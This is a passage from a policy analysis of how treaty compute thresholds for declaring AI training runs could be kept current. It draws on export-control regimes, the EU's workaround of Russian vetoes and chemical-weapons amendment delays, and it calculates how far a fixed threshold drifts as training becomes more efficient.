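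In June 2026 SIPRI noted that negotiations over new entries are often lengthy even without a veto, and that Russia has also blocked additions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile export regime. The United States, long a leading member of these groups, has become less involved. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

#### Listing items without consensus

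Governments have responded by controlling the blocked items under their own laws. Since 2024 the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others have built "largely harmonized, but legally separate" controls on quantum technology, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis that The Quantum Insider reported in *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026). Wassenaar still contributed to these national controls. SIPRI notes that Wassenaar members had discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and industrial 3D printing there before governments listed them at home.

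The EU's common list is supposed to follow international commitments, which made it legally difficult to add items that a regime had not agreed on. In January 2024 the European Commission called for a way to include items that most members of a regime supported but a few had blocked. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) sets out the solution. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and the Commission could then treat these commitments as a basis for the new entries. In an explanatory text, the European Commission (2025) blamed the difficulty of reaching agreement in the regimes on Russia's behaviour since it invaded Ukraine.

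The new entries cover quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The Commission adopted them on 8 September. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to object, according to the University of Liège European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The entries took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the member states' promises but almost 22 months after the Commission's original paper. The EU therefore took slightly longer to bypass Russia than the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took to reach an agreement with it.

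An EU country can also list an item on its own. The Commission publishes these national lists, most recently in July 2026, and other EU countries may then require licences for the same items, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). This lets one government act quickly and others follow without negotiating a common text.

This workaround suits export controls because each government restricts only its own exporters. It would be much less useful for declarations. If China opposed a lower threshold for declaring training runs, the United States and its allies could still adopt it among themselves, but they would learn nothing more about Chinese runs.

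### How far a fixed threshold drifts

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, then after $t$ years a run at a fixed threshold can match one that would originally have needed $r^t$ times as much. The Novichok amendment took 600 days from proposal to entry into force, so $t = 600/365 \approx 1.64$. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI assumed for its draft, the threshold would drift by

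$$3^{1.64} \approx 6,$$

and at the sixfold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, by

$$6^{1.64} \approx 19.$$

The table applies the same calculation to other intervals.

| Interval | Length | Drift at 3 times a year | Drift at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol annexes, from the Board's decision to entry into force | 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Unopposed change to the chemical schedules, with every deadline used in full | 360 days | 3 | 6 |
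| Novichok amendment, from proposal to entry into force | 600 days | 6 | 19 |
| Novichok amendment, from the Salisbury attack to entry into force | 826 days | 12 | 57 |
| Nuclear suppliers' changes of July 2023, to IAEA publication | 33 months | 20 | 140 |

Suppose states wanted to know about every model at least as capable as one trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP on the day they proposed that threshold. If the threshold took effect 600 days later, developers could by then reach the same ability with about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at the slower rate or $5 \times 10^{23}$ at the faster one, and the threshold would miss those runs. A state proposing a change would therefore have to forecast the pace of progress and choose a number that suits the date on which it takes effect.

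The largest training runs would keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold would cover more of them but miss capable models trained in smaller runs.

### Faster ways to change an AI threshold

#### A technical body

The MIRI draft would let its new technical body change the thresholds, much as the IAEA Board can amend the Additional Protocol's annexes, and the process could be as quick. The body would also see declarations and inspection reports that outside researchers do not, so it should be able to estimate the pace of progress better than they can.

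The estimate would still be open to dispute, because published figures for yearly improvement differ widely. A body with that much discretion would make political decisions, however qualified its members were. If the American and Chinese vetoes in the draft extended to thresholds, the body could act quickly only when the two governments already agreed.

#### The Commission's power over the EU threshold

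The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to change the $10^{25}$ threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend this period by another three. Either can block the change, but a single member state cannot. The Act grants the Commission this power for five years at a time, and either institution can revoke it.

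Over three months, the drift is only about 1.3-fold at the slower rate and 1.6-fold at the faster one. The Commission has nevertheless kept the original figure so far. American state laws are less flexible. Under California's SB 53, for example, a state department recommends each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

An international version could work the same way if members could block a change only as a group. EU governments accept this arrangement partly because they already share a court, a parliament and many other laws. The United States and China share none of these, and each would want to be able to block a change alone.

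#### Automatic adjustment

If states wrote a yearly efficiency adjustment into the agreement, they would need to consent only once. A government that later disliked the result would have to persuade the others to stop the next reduction.

Even a wrong factor would remove much of the drift. If the agreement assumed threefold improvement a year and the true rate was sixfold, the threshold would be about 3 times too high after 600 days, compared with 19 times for a fixed threshold. If the rates were reversed, the threshold would be about 3 times too low, and developers would file some unnecessary declarations. The error compounds, so after five years the threshold would be off by a factor of 32.

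The adjustment would also need a floor. If a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP fell by a factor of six each year, a single H100 could reach it in less than four years. Long before then, states would have to decide whether a FLOP threshold was still worth having.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date would force governments to reconsider a threshold even if nobody had proposed a change. One might have prompted the IAEA Board, for instance, to review the Additional Protocol's annexes. The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens if negotiators fail to agree on a new number.

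If the duty to declare lapsed with the threshold, a government that wanted to hide its training runs could block the renewal and wait. If the old threshold stayed in force, the expiry date would achieve little. A better fallback would be a lower threshold, perhaps a tenth of the old one, which would give a government that wanted less reporting a reason to negotiate. But a government that wanted more reporting could refuse every compromise and let the lower threshold take effect. A moderate reduction, close to the estimated drift, would give neither side much reason to want negotiations to fail.

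### Raising and lowering a threshold

Raising a declaration threshold is easy to administer because it frees some companies from reporting, and the change can take effect the next day. Lowering it brings in companies that may never have filed a declaration, and governments may need new regulations first, as the American and Canadian delays after the Novichok amendment show. National laws could shorten this delay by referring to the international threshold "as amended", so that changes apply without further legislation, although some parliaments would object to giving up the power to decide on them.

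Politics also favours raising thresholds. Removing an entry from an export list can benefit exporters in every member state. Wassenaar members raised their limit for computers 93-fold by consensus, while the additions they considered most urgent have failed. AI companies in the United States and China would probably welcome a higher threshold, and few would lobby for a lower one.

Declaration thresholds should be easier to lower than a simple consensus rule would allow, because a threshold that is too high can do more harm than one that is too low. A low threshold gives inspectors some useless reports until states correct it, whereas a dangerous model may appear under a high one without any government abroad hearing of it, and a later correction will not remove the model. However, a government that has told a rival about a training run cannot take the information back, so states would want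 good confidentiality rules before they agreed to quick reductions.

Changing a ceiling on training needs more care than changing a declaration threshold. Lowering the ceiling can make a half-finished project illegal and waste the money already spent on it, while raising it could permit the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. A quick, easily reversed procedure is reasonable for deciding who must report, but it would be reckless for raising a ceiling, at least for anyone who shares MIRI's fears.

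Consent is a practical problem as well as a legal one. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have outvoted Russia and accepted its displeasure. But if only two countries had developers capable of the largest training runs, outvoting one would achieve very little, because that country could leave the agreement or stop sending honest declarations.

As a compromise, states could agree on a range and let a technical body move the threshold within it. For example, the body could set the declaration threshold anywhere between $10^{23}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP, but a threshold outside that range would need the consent of all the main powers. States would know from the start the smallest run they might have to declare. If the threshold started at the top, this hundredfold range would last about four years at threefold yearly improvement and about two and a half years at sixfold. Either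 would be enough time for an amendment as slow as the Novichok one, provided that states began negotiating the next range well before the threshold reached the bottom of the current one.
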